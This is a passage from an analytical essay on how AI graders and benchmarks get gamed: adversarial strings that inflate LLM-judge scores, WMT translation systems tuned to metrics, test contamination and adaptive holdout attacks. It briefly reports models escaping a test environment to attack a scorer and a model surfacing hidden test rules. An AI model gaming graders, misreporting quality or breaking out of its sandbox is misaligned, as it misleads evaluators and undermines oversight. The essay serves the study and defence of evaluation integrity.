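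Whether an attack found on one grader works on another seems to depend on how similar the two are. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) found that changes optimised against small open models that take both images and text also raised scores from larger models in the same families. Some also worked on closed commercial models. Li, Wu and Liu found strings on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based grader that scores answers from 1 to 5. The grader gave 4 or more to 80.9% of poor answers with the strings, compared with 37.7% without them.

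Earlier studies of text judges had similar results. In a 2024 study described by Al Masoud and colleagues, Raina, Liusie and Gales used a small open model to find short phrases that raised scores from larger models, including GPT-3.5. The phrases worked better on judges that scored one answer at a time than on judges that compared two. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks transferred between open models 50% to 63% of the time, and that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were less vulnerable than the open models.

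Transfer can also fail almost completely. Li, Wu and Liu tried the strings from their six general-purpose judges on four judges that specialise in checking answers, and the outcome was different for each.

| Specialised judge | Questions on which at least one string worked |
|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 96% to nearly 100% on three datasets, 49% on the fourth |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 2% to 11% |
| Master-RM | 2% to 10% |
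| General-Verifier | Under 4% |

The figures exaggerate the practical risk because they count a question as a successful attack if any string from a large pool works, and because each string replaced the whole answer. When the researchers added the strings to actual wrong answers, the average success rate was 58.1% on Omni-Judge and zero on Qwen2.5-RLVR and Master-RM.

General-Verifier failed in a different way, although it looks like the safest of the four. Another type of test string succeeded against it on 32% of the questions in one dataset. When the researchers trained a small model on General-Verifier's scores, all five runs ended with the model producing unfinished solutions, which General-Verifier approved because it had filled in the missing answers itself. An attack that doesn't transfer to a grader shows only that the grader lacks that particular weakness, so it is little evidence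 of what a developer with access to the scores could find.

The null model is another example. The handmade text that won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge won only 2.9% and 0.4% with two Llama-3 judges. Zheng and colleagues then ran their search directly on the Llama-3 judges and won about 95% of comparisons on both, so being different from GPT-4 did not protect those judges from a direct search.

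Using gradients on a substitute grader may not help much. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used its own testing system, RobustJudge, to compare fifteen attacks, of which eight were fixed changes to an answer and seven were searches. On machine translation, the most effective was a fixed template that combined several known tricks. In about 95% of cases it raised scores by more than any change in quality could explain, and in 51% of comparisons it led the judges to prefer a deliberately poor translation to a good one. Attacks that used another model's gradients or searched its vocabulary produced no net gain on average. A gradient search may fit the details of one set of weights too closely, whereas common tricks exploit the way many judges process their instructions. The searches had fixed budgets, though, so longer ones might have done better.

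An attack's success also depends on the grading prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues found that the same attack made a Llama model choose the poor translation 7% of the time with one prompt and 73% of the time with another. A developer with the weights but not the prompt would have to guess how the grader behaves in use, although Zheng and colleagues' success with paraphrased templates suggests that a thorough search can often overcome this.

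A higher score on a second grader can reflect a real improvement rather than transferred gaming. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes attacks on chatbots that researchers optimised against one judge and then checked with another. Most of the improvement remained, but checking with a second judge can't distinguish a real improvement from an error that both judges share.

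### A test of a commercial judge

Most of these experiments used graders that researchers could run themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud that scores answers from 0 to 10. They didn't know which models, prompts or defences it used, so they were in nearly the same position as a developer who can get scores from a private grader but can't see its weights.

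They first tried six attacks designed for other judges, and the scores barely changed. They then had a language model repeatedly rewrite a flawed answer, guided by the scores the service returned. This produced no stable increase either. Finally, they added long stretches of irrelevant text to the rewritten answer. The overall score moved between about 4 and 8 as the length changed, although the faulty part stayed the same. With a second version of the service, PAI-Judge Plus, the score fell to about 1 at some lengths and reached about 8 at another.

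Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a real withheld grader, and its results are somewhat encouraging for testers. Attacks from elsewhere failed, as did a modest search using scores. But the researchers tested only one answer, and the results of the attack that worked swung erratically with length. A developer could exploit those swings by trying many lengths and keeping the best, if the service allowed enough queries and the same length worked for other answers. The test doesn't show whether either condition holds.

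### Free, limited and absent queries

Withholding the weights gives little protection if queries are free and nobody monitors them. Developers can train on the scores or search with them, as Tiwari, Wang, Zheng and their colleagues did, and they can find large errors without gradients. Gradient search may still be quicker on some graders, such as the smaller Skywork one.

Limits on queries make a bigger difference. The searches described here used the following numbers of scores, calculated from the sizes of the experiments.

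| Search | Scores used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | About 800 to 3,200 | Judges accepted 30% of the wrong answers they would previously have rejected |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judge | At least 3,840 | Constant answer's win rate rose from 76.8% to 86.5% |
| Li, Wu and Liu, 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge | 8,000 per run | The judge accepted 200 or more wrong answers in 5 of 10 runs on one dataset |
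| Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3 judges | At least 65,536 each | Constant answer's win rate rose from under 3% to about 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80,000 per pass through the practice questions | Gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers |

A leaderboard that accepts one entry a week and returns a single average gives each developer 52 numbers a year, which is too few for any of these searches. Several of them could run on a service that allowed a few thousand scores a month, especially if the developer opened more than one account.

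The number of scores a system needs to find a grader's error depends on how often its answers happen to exploit that error. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) reason that if a system uses a trick in a fraction p of its answers, and the grader accepts the trick a fraction f of the time, then N scored answers will include about N × p × f rewarded uses. They planted fourteen tricks in a small model at different rates, then trained it against seven graders. In all twelve of the main runs where a trick took hold, the first to take hold was the one with the highest p × f at the start. The grader's weakness alone (f) predicted the first trick in only six of the twelve.

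Each of these tricks earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. Suppose the tenant chatbot cites an irrelevant statute in 2% of its answers and the grader wrongly rewards 60% of those citations. A thousand scored answers would then include about 12 rewarded citations, and at that rate reaching 234 would take 19,500 scores. The true number would be lower, because the chatbot would cite statutes more often as training rewarded it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, tricks collected rewards at between 1.2 and 3.4 times their starting rate, which would reduce the total to between about 6,000 and 16,000 scores.

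Limits therefore protect well against accidental discovery of rare errors. In one run where Lyu and colleagues had planted nothing, the tricks appeared only five times in 76,800 answers, and none took hold. Limits protect less well when errors are common. Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training started, which helps explain why the models needed so few scores. Limits also don't help much against a developer who already knows which trick to try, since a few queries are enough to check whether it works.

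A developer could also spend its quota on building a copy of the grader, then search the copy as much as it liked. The proxies that Gao and colleagues trained on the gold grader's labels were such copies, and were of little use when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though newer models might need fewer. A developer that used a better copy would get most of the real improvement, but would risk a lower score from the withheld grader if it tuned too far.

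Withholding the weights gives the most protection when developers also can't query the grader, because they can then neither run gradient search on it nor train on its scores. They can still use tricks that work on many judges, or tune to a public grader that may share the withheld one's errors. Shared errors are more likely if the tester fine-tuned a popular open model than if it trained a grader on different data from a different starting point. The protection also lasts only as long as the tester returns little information, because developers can learn something about what the grader rewards from each published score.

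Premise 3 is therefore true mainly because access to the weights removes the cost and limits of scoring and lets developers score unobserved, and less because it provides gradients. The technical half of premise 5 holds only as long as the tester withholds the weights, restricts scoring, and keeps its grader different enough from public graders that developers can't practise on those instead.

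## Whether developers tune to public graders

Premise 4 is that developers have reason to tune to a grader and that they do so. Most of the experiments described so far can't show this, because researchers designed them to find out what tuning would do. The best evidence from practice comes from machine translation. The field has used graders with public weights for years, its developers publish their methods, and people at an annual contest rate many of the translations the graders have already scored.

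### The WMT contests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the contest, which it calls the general translation task. The organisers release new texts in several languages, and teams submit translations. The organisers also collect translations from commercial services and general-purpose language models.

In 2024, 28 teams entered the WMT general translation task, too many for people to judge every system. The organisers first ranked the systems with two learned metrics that anyone can download (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). MetricX-23-XL, from Google, compares a translation with a human reference. CometKiwi-DA-XL, from the translation company Unbabel, is a relative of COMET that needs only the source text and the translation.

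For each language pair, the organisers rescaled the two metrics so that the best of N systems got 1 and the worst got N. AutoRank is the average of the two rescaled scores. A system gets 1.0 only if it comes first, or very nearly first, on both metrics.

Bilingual annotators, many of them professional translators, then judged about 10 to 15 systems in each language pair. For most pairs they marked every error as minor or major and scored the passage from 0 to 100. The human ranking was the official one. The organisers grouped systems into one cluster when their scores weren't reliably different, and counted every machine system in the top cluster as a winner.

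A good AutoRank still had some value to a team, because the organisers used it to decide which systems people would judge, and it remained the official result for the rest.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Many translation teams use a metric to choose among candidate translations, often by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system generates several candidates, the metric scores each one against the others as though they were human references, and the system returns the candidate with the highest average score. A translation that resembles many other plausible translations is unlikely to be badly wrong. In decision theory, Bayes risk is expected loss, and the chosen candidate has the lowest expected loss if each of the others is equally likely to be right.

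Take the German sentence "Der Vermieter hat die Kaution zurückgezahlt", which means that the landlord has repaid the deposit. "Kaution" can also mean bail. With invented scores, three candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | Scores against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: The landlord returned the deposit. | 0.90 (B), 0.70 (C) | 0.80 |
| B: The landlord paid back the deposit. | 0.90 (A), 0.60 (C) | 0.75 |
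| C: The landlord returned the bail. | 0.70 (A), 0.60 (B) | 0.65 |

The system returns A, which is correct. But suppose the metric barely distinguishes a deposit from bail, and scores the match between A and C at 0.95 and between B and C at 0.92. The averages become 0.925 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.935 for C, so the system returns C, the mistranslation.

MBR lets a team optimise for a metric that needs human references, even though the team has none for the contest texts. It requires many scores but no gradients. Comparing each of 100 candidates with the other 99 takes 9,900 scores for one passage, and the 2024 contest had about a thousand passages in most language pairs, which makes about ten million scores per pair. A team with the weights can compute these on its own machines, but no tester is likely to supply that many, so a team without the weights would have to use another grader.

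### Unbabel's entry in 2024

Unbabel's own entry, Unbabel-Tower70B, had an AutoRank of 1.0 in all eleven language pairs. In the human evaluation it was among the winners in eight, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Those totals understate the gap between the two rankings, because every system in the top cluster counts as a winner. Tower had the highest average human score of any machine system in only one pair, English to Czech. In English to Spanish it came fifth with 88.9, while the leading system, Dubformer, had 93.4.

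Kocmi and colleagues think this probably happened because they had ranked the systems with COMET, the metric Tower also used for MBR, though the versions differed. *TOWER-V2* (Rei, Pombal and colleagues, 2024) explains that Tower wrote 100 candidates for each passage and used MBR with COMET-22, which was not one of the two ranking metrics. A second method reranked the candidates using Tower's own probabilities and four reference-free metrics from the COMET family. One of the four was CometKiwi-XL, which appears to be the model the organisers used. The final entry kept the MBR choice unless all four metrics scored the second method's choice higher. Tower's translations therefore depended mainly on COMET-22, a relative of one of the ranking metrics, and partly on that ranking metric itself.

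Rei and colleagues kept the other ranking metric, the MetricX family, out of Tower's development to use it as an independent check, but Tower led on MetricX too. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) gives Tower a MetricX error score of 2.5 for English to Icelandic, against 3.4 for Dubformer and 3.6 for Claude. The human judges rated both Dubformer and Claude above Tower.

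Selecting among candidates can't fully explain the Icelandic result. On a larger MetricX model, Tower's error score was 1.70 with a single translation, already better than Claude's 2.19, and selection lowered it to 1.14. Unbabel had also used a CometKiwi metric to screen some of the model's training data, which may have contributed to Tower's lead before selection. Alternatively, MetricX may be inaccurate for Icelandic.

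CUNI-GA, a 2024 entry from Charles University in Prague, shows a larger mismatch on one metric. It had the second-highest CometKiwi score of 26 systems for English to Czech, but about a dozen had a better MetricX score, and human judges placed it twelfth of the fifteen machine systems they rated. Tuning to CometKiwi would produce this pattern, although the scores alone don't prove that it did. MetricX has a different design, and its lower ranking of CUNI-GA was a warning in this case, but AutoRank averaged the two scores and placed the system fourth.

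Tower is good evidence that developers tune to graders, but poor evidence that publication allows it. Unbabel develops the COMET metrics, so it would have had the weights even if it had kept them private. Unbabel also does not seem to have been trying to win the automatic ranking. Rei and colleagues note that the final results depended only on human evaluation, and they presumably used the metrics because they expected better translations.

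### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The next year, the organisers broadened the set of graders to three learned metrics and two LLM judges (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). They kept the same CometKiwi model, replaced MetricX-23 with MetricX-24, and added XCOMET-XL, another relative of COMET. The judges were GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, both prompted with GEMBA, a published method for obtaining translation scores. The organisers hoped that the judges would reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their outputs, but they still warned entrants in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might favour such systems.

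Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on Tencent's 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. People judged sixteen of the pairs and placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the winners in fourteen, while Shy's results varied widely.

| Language pair (Shy first automatically in all) | Shy's human score | Shy's place among machine systems | Best other machine system |
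|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | −2.5 (error penalty) | 1st | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −2.7 |
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 2nd | Algharb, 88.4 |
| English to Czech | 87.1 | 2nd | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 4th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 5th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 7th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | Joint 12th | GPT-4.1, 77.0 |

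These places are approximate because the annotators often disagreed. On passages that all the annotators of a language pair rated, their scores correlated at only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. But Shy dropped in the human ranking in nearly every pair, and each pair had different annotators, so noise is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy's training may explain the discrepancy. Its developers used reinforcement learning with scores from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA running on DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used neither grader, but it did use similar ones. It included XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and GPT-4.1 and Command A judges that used the same method as the DeepSeek judge. Shy therefore probably led the ranking because training on some graders raised its scores from related ones. Shy is also more relevant than Tower to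 the argument about publication, because its developers trained it with XCOMET models made by another company.

OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-4.1, one of the five graders, but a team can still copy a judging prompt and run it on an open model, as Shy's developers did with GEMBA. AutoRank combines all five graders, so Shy's lead doesn't show how much its score from GPT-4.1 rose.

The Egyptian Arabic result probably has another cause. Many systems wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety the task required. The seven systems with the best automatic scores all got less than 35 from the human judges. Kocmi and colleagues point out that metrics without a label for the target language would probably not detect that a system had used the wrong variety. A system could make this mistake without being tuned to a grader, though tuning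 it to one of these metrics would not correct the mistake.

Shy was not unusual in using graders. Of the 36 teams, 11 reported MBR and 9 separately mentioned quality estimation, or scoring translations without a reference. Fifteen described elaborate ways of preparing training data, such as filtering it with an LLM judge or a CometKiwi metric. The organisers encouraged this by publishing CometKiwi scores for the training texts they recommended. Teams in this field treat tuning to a public grader as an ordinary engineering technique and report it openly.

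For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that people would judge almost every submitted system and that it would not release preliminary automatic results. It gave no reason for either change. A high preliminary score could no longer help a team in the main contest, but at least one team still used reranking. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares its candidates with one another in a round-robin vote. Its developers report that the results agree with human judgement much better than those of standard reranking methods. Their decision to keep reranking suggests that they did it mainly to get better translations.

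### Whether a related grader gives an independent check

A tester might hope to avoid inflated scores by ranking systems with a grader that nobody had tuned to. The metric-interference study by Pombal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Tower, tests this idea. Normally a metric M gives the score

q = M(x, h(x), r)

where x is the source text, h(x) is the system's translation and r is the human reference. Under interference this becomes

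q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

because the translation itself now depends on a metric M′. The two metrics can be the same, or they can share errors. The interference is direct if M′ chooses among finished translations, as in MBR, and indirect if it affects the system's weights through training.

To study indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues used three metrics, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, to choose training data for copies of a 2-billion-parameter model. They selected 80,000 examples with each metric from the same pool of ten million, and the three selections barely overlapped. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data selected with it. If three developers had each filtered their data with a different metric, the tester's choice of grader could have determined whose model ranked first.

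To test for direct interference, they had a smaller version of Tower translate from English to Chinese and used different metrics to choose among its candidate translations. BLEURT is another learned metric, from Google. For the baseline, the system produced one translation by taking the most probable next word at each step.

| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (errors, lower is better) | chrF |
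|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT scores each fell slightly when the other metric was the target, but only for English to Chinese. In the other three language directions, the learned metrics gave consistent results for MBR. CometKiwi and MetricX scores improved under both methods, although neither metric was a target. A tester who had kept MetricX secret would have seen an improvement of about 7% and might have taken it as independent confirmation.

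Some of that improvement may be real. To help separate real gains from inflated scores, Pombal and colleagues compared MBR with an improvement that didn't use a metric, replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion-parameter one. After that change, COMET and chrF agreed on more than 70% of passages about whether the translation had become better or worse. After MBR with COMET, they agreed on about 63%, and on most of the rest, COMET rose while chrF fell. The system-wide disagreement therefore came from a minority of passages. MBR with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores, though less strongly. The researchers found the same kind of distortion for Tower when they compared COMET with human ratings from the 2024 contest.

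Pombal and colleagues then checked which metrics would have ranked Tower correctly against its rivals in that contest. Their measure equals 1 when a metric agrees with the human judges on which system in each pair is better and on how certain the result is. COMET scored 0.828 even though Tower had tuned to it, while MetricX scored 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820, so switching to either of them would not have made the ranking more accurate. The string-matching metric chrF was much less exposed to interference, but it scored only 0.596 because it is a poor judge of translation in general. The researchers conclude that replacing one metric with a similar one isn't enough, and they propose a statistical correction called MINTADJUST.

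LLM judges had the same problem. Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned for grading, gave the baseline translations from Chinese to English an average of 3.54. When Prometheus was used to choose the translations, its average rose to 4.06, but scores on two specialised translation metrics fell, COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second LLM judge, InstructScore, also rated the translations chosen by Prometheus slightly higher than the baseline, and Prometheus did the same for those chosen by InstructScore. Without human ratings of these translations, it isn't certain whether the LLM judges or the translation metrics were right.

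The benefit of withholding a grader depends on how much its errors differ from those of public graders. MetricX has a different developer and underlying model from COMET, yet it still overrated Tower in some languages. Pombal and colleagues suggest that learned translation metrics share weaknesses because they have similar designs and training data. A secret grader made in the same way would probably share many of those weaknesses.

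### How much the translations improved

Unbabel and Tencent could fairly reply that their translation systems were good and that the metrics had helped. Rei and colleagues had Unbabel's linguists rate 100 of Tower's translations in each of two language pairs. With MBR, the average rating rose from 85.43 to 88.50 for English to German and from 84.11 to 85.47 for English to Chinese, and both gains were statistically significant. The test was small and the raters worked for the company, but the result is consistent with that of the contest, in which Tower won more language pairs than any other participating team's system.

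Shy was a strong system, although the automatic ranking overrated it by placing it first. Human judges gave it one of the five highest machine scores in 13 of the 16 language pairs, even though it competed with much larger commercial models. It was also the best system in the contest's category for open models with at most 20 billion parameters. A researcher who re-marked 40 of the English-to-Serbian documents in detail found 15 error-free translations: seven by Gemini, five by Shy and three by human translators.

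The 2025 results also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The organisers entered Command A with a simple translation prompt, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, a version adapted with filtered and synthetic data, preference training and MBR. People judged both versions in eight language pairs.

| Language pair | AutoRank, original to adapted (lower is better) | Human score, original to adapted |
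|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 to 3.6 | 76.4 to 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 to 1.3 | 86.4 to 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 to 3.9 | 84.0 to 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 to 2.6 | 73.2 to 75.5 |
| English to Korean (error penalty) | 6.0 to 2.9 | −4.7 to −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 to 6.4 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 to 2.1 | 86.8 to 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 to 4.1 | 74.0 to 34.6 |

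The adapted version had a better AutoRank in all eight pairs and a higher human score in six, although the differences in human score for Italian, Korean and Maasai are too small to be sure of. For Italian, it ranked second by AutoRank, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fifth by human score. For Egyptian Arabic, its human score fell by more than half while its AutoRank improved. A tester with only the automatic scores would have had no reason to check Arabic more closely than Czech.

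The comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning to a grader, because the team changed several things at once. Command A was also one of AutoRank's judges, and LLM judges tend to favour their own model family, but that bias should have helped both versions.

In translation, tuning to a grader usually brings some real improvement along with some gaming, as the curves of Gao and colleagues would predict for moderate optimisation. The gaming mostly distorts the ranking of the leading systems, which are so close in quality that modest score inflation is enough to put the wrong one first.

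### General-purpose language models

There is much less evidence about general-purpose models. Developers certainly train on public graders, which is the purpose of open reward models such as the Skywork family. But it would be an obvious mistake to rank the resulting systems on a leaderboard using one of those same reward models. It is harder to know how often developers tune to the LLM judges that leaderboards do use.

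The closest evidence again comes from WMT. Kocmi and colleagues note that some entrants in 2025 used the GEMBA prompt directly as a training signal. GEMBA prompts a general-purpose language model, so a developer could use a chatbot leaderboard's judging prompt in the same way. But these entrants were building translation systems, so their choice doesn't show what chatbot developers do.

Prompt optimisation can also tune a product to a grader unintentionally. Any team that lets software rewrite its prompts to raise a judge's score could end up with something like the keyword preamble in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. But this is one account of one search, so it doesn't show how many deployed products contain such a preamble.

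Better-known demonstrations are weaker evidence for premise 4. Zheng and colleagues topped a chatbot leaderboard by giving the same answer to every prompt, but they were researchers exposing a flaw rather than developers promoting a product. The search engines with built-in LLM judges come closer to ordinary practice, but they distort a leaderboard only if it uses the same judge or a similar one.

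Tuning to judges could be common among chatbot developers despite the lack of documented cases. WMT cases such as Unbabel's and Tencent's became known because the teams described their methods and people then rated the same translations that the metrics had scored. A company that releases a chatbot may never say which graders it used in training, and few leaderboards follow an automatic ranking with a human one on the same answers.

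The incentive to tune may be even stronger on leaderboards that rank general-purpose models by a grader's score. WMT's official ranking came from people, so a team that only inflated its metric scores gained little. On a leaderboard ranked by the grader, the same inflation can raise a product's position. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for machine translation and plausible for general-purpose models, but nobody has yet measured how often developers of general-purpose models tune to the graders that rank them.

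## What benchmark contamination and held-out tests show about a fixed grader

Researchers have often measured what happens when test questions reach developers. Their results only partly indicate what publishing a grader would do, because leaked questions and published graders inflate scores in different ways.

### Memorised questions and systematic errors

A system that has memorised a test question scores higher only on that question. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them leak, and a chatbot would have answered 60% of those 50 correctly anyway. Memorising the answers turns 20 wrong answers into right ones and raises the chatbot's score by 2 percentage points. If the tester replaces the 50 questions, the gain disappears.

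A systematic error in a grader affects every question on which a system can trigger it. The tenant chatbot that cites a statute in every reply gets extra credit on all 1,000 questions, and on the next 1,000 too, even if nobody outside the testing body has seen them.

The difference between a reported score and true quality is the sum of two errors:

- item error: the score on these questions minus the average score the grader would give on all questions of this kind
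- grader error: that average score minus true quality

Item error is large if the system has memorised the questions or the tester has too few of them. Writing new questions removes most of this error but does not change grader error. A tester can hide the questions, the grader, both or neither, and each choice therefore has different results.

| | Public grader | Hidden grader |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | Developers can memorise the questions and score practice answers without limit. Outsiders can rerun the whole test. | Developers can memorise the questions, but have to guess what the grader overrates or learn it from scores. Outsiders can read the answers but can't rerun the verdicts. |
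| Hidden questions | Developers can't memorise the questions, but can tune to the grader on questions of their own. Outsiders can study the grader but can't rerun the test. | Developers can do neither, as long as the tester releases few scores. Outsiders can't check the questions or the grader. |

The WMT translation contests use hidden questions and mostly public graders. New texts every year prevent memorisation, but Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT still got an inflated automatic ranking in 2025.

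Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that hiding the questions solves only one of five contamination problems, that of a model training on the questions themselves. The model's training data may still include the published case reports behind the questions, the outcome it is supposed to predict, or the same type of problem with different numbers. The model may also look up the answer during the test. They treat gaming the grader as a separate problem because it changes how the scorer treats an answer, not what information the system has.

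The two problems can occur together. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer.

### Recent measurements of contamination

Truong and colleagues cite an early sign of contamination, a 2023 finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. Researchers now have more direct evidence, because some models write out test questions that were not in the prompt.

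*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are language models not yet trained as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

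When the researchers then marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjustment is harsh, since it puts ERNIE's HumanEval score below 4% and ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But the method also misses questions that a model has memorised in different words. The amount of inflation is therefore uncertain, although ERNIE's first place was clearly unreliable.

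Measuring how much exposure raises a score requires controlling which questions a model sees. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh trained pairs of copies of two models and gave each copy in a pair the facts for a different half of the tasks. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose facts the copy had seen. Rewording the tasks left this gain almost unchanged, so a tester can't repair a leaked question just by rephrasing it. Restructuring the tasks reduced the gain to between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

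The copies scored about 25%, no better than guessing, on tasks whose facts they had not seen. The design guaranteed that the gain would be confined to the leaked items, because knowing one arbitrary fact can't help with another. Real test questions often share facts and methods, so memorising some may help a little with others.

Further training can also weaken the effect of a leak. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, but additional training on fresh data reduced the gain. By contrast, each further round of training on a grader's scores can strengthen the behaviour the grader overrates.

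A benchmark's grading rules can leak, as well as its questions. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks and grades the results with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify any vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During normal work, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. These counts are rough because another model did the counting and each task was attempted only once.

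Knowing those vocal ranges helps with one task, so a leak of this kind does about as much damage as a leaked question. A general habit of writing for graders could affect many more tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes the earlier model reasoning at length about what a "grader" would want, even in tasks without one. This reasoning didn't obviously help it. On most of LatchBio's biology tests, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, even though its coding scores matched those of much stronger models.

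### Keeping the questions hidden

Many testers now keep their questions private. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models for dangerous behaviour with 17 benchmarks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* says the company keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, and its developers release only sample questions that are not in the test.

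Private test questions are hard to protect when a system runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the developer every question. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published research which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million benchmark samples to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The survey counted samples sent under terms that allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models, so the figure doesn't show how many samples OpenAI trained on.

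A grader is easier to keep secret than test questions because it can run on the tester's own machines, where it receives a system's answers and returns only scores. A tester can use the same hidden grader on hundreds of hosted systems without sending it to anyone, whereas the developer of the first hosted system could keep a copy of the questions after a single test. But scores also reveal information, and developers can use them to tune their systems until the test is no longer a good measure, even if nobody sees the questions.

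### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden test

A score on a hidden test fairly estimates how a system would do on new questions only if the developer chose the system without using that test. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains how machine learning contests break this condition. A team submits a model, sees its score, changes the model and submits again. After enough rounds, the model is partly fitted to quirks of those particular questions, and its score can keep rising after its real accuracy has stopped improving.

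The damage depends on whether developers use earlier scores to design later submissions. Suppose a hidden test has n questions, each marked right or wrong, and a developer fixes k systems before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard result, which is that the probability of any of the k scores being wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the largest error a tester should expect, √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 4,000 questions, this error is 2.1 percentage points for one system and 3.6 points for 1,000 systems. It grows slowly with the number of systems, k, because k appears only inside the logarithm.

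Blum and Hardt then describe an attack that uses the scores. It works on any test with two possible answers per question and requires no knowledge of the subject.

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

With 4,000 questions, the kept lists are right about 50.6% of the time on average. A majority vote among 500 such lists combines their small advantages and scores about 61%. On new questions the same method would score 50%, because its advantage comes only from guesses that happened to match this test.

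| Submissions (k) | Largest error to expect if the developer fixes all systems in advance | Typical error of the final score in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 4.0 points | 31 points |

In general, the error for fixed systems grows with √(log k / n), while the attack's error grows at first with √(k / n). A single adaptive step is enough to cause this faster growth, since only the attack's final submission depends on earlier scores. Rounding the scores isn't much of a defence either, because Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the tester rounds to steps of 1/√n, about 1.6 points here.

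### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The two best-known defences both limit what each score reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method called Thresholdout for a tester with both public and hidden questions.

1. Calculate the system's average score on the public questions and on the hidden ones.
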